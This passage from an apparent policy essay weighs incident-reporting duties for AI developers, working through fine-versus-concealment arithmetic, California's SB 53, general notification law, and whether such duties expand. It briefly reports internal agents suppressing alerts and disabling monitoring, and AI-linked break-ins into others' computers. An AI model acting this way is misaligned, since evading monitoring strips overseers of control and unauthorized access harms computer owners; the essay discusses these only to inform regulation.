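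A duty to report works only if hiding an accident costs more than reporting it. In the earlier example, a developer that reports its $10 million accident expects to pay $6 million. If it hides the accident, it has a 10% chance of paying the damages plus a fine, so the fine would have to exceed $50 million to make hiding more expensive. If protected whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 50%, any fine above $2 million would be enough. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be too low in both cases.

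Some of these duties might not need to be specific to AI. California already requires hacked companies to tell people when an intruder takes certain personal information, but this puts the duty on the victim of the hack. Legislators could also require anyone who learns that their software has entered someone else's computer without permission to promptly tell the computer's owner. This would be general law, because the duty would apply whether or not the software involved AI, and it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

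A duty to notify victims wouldn't cover warning signs that stay inside a company. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Nobody outside the company was affected, so there was no victim to notify, but a regulator or an insurer would want to know. A duty to report that kind of incident would almost certainly have to be an AI-specific rule.

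### Whether small duties stay small

People who oppose even these duties reply that small rules tend to grow. An agency that collects reports needs staff, the staff find more problems, and each scandal brings demands for new powers. The companies best able to handle the paperwork can then push for more requirements. California's proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors, for example, came less than a year after SB 53 took effect.

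Older disclosure laws grew mostly by requiring companies to disclose more, and they did not turn into licensing requirements for making chemicals or storing data. The federal toxic-release reports that exposed the weakness of Responsible Care covered about 300 chemicals at first and now cover nearly 800. California's data breach law took effect in 2003, and legislators later extended it to medical information and online passwords. By 2018 every state had a similar law.

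Legislators have also narrowed or delayed AI rules. SB 53 dropped the compulsory audits in the bill that preceded it, and Colorado postponed its AI Act. The proposals of November 2026 followed the summer's break-ins, which would probably have led to demands for stricter laws even without SB 53. AI laws could still expand, but legislators can limit that risk by making a duty expire unless they vote to renew it.

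Setting the threshold for reports may be harder. California's is so high that the break-in didn't have to be reported. But MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If developers had to report 20,000 of them and officials spent two hours on each, reading them would take about 20 people a year, and a report of the next attack on a stranger's computers might be among the last they read.
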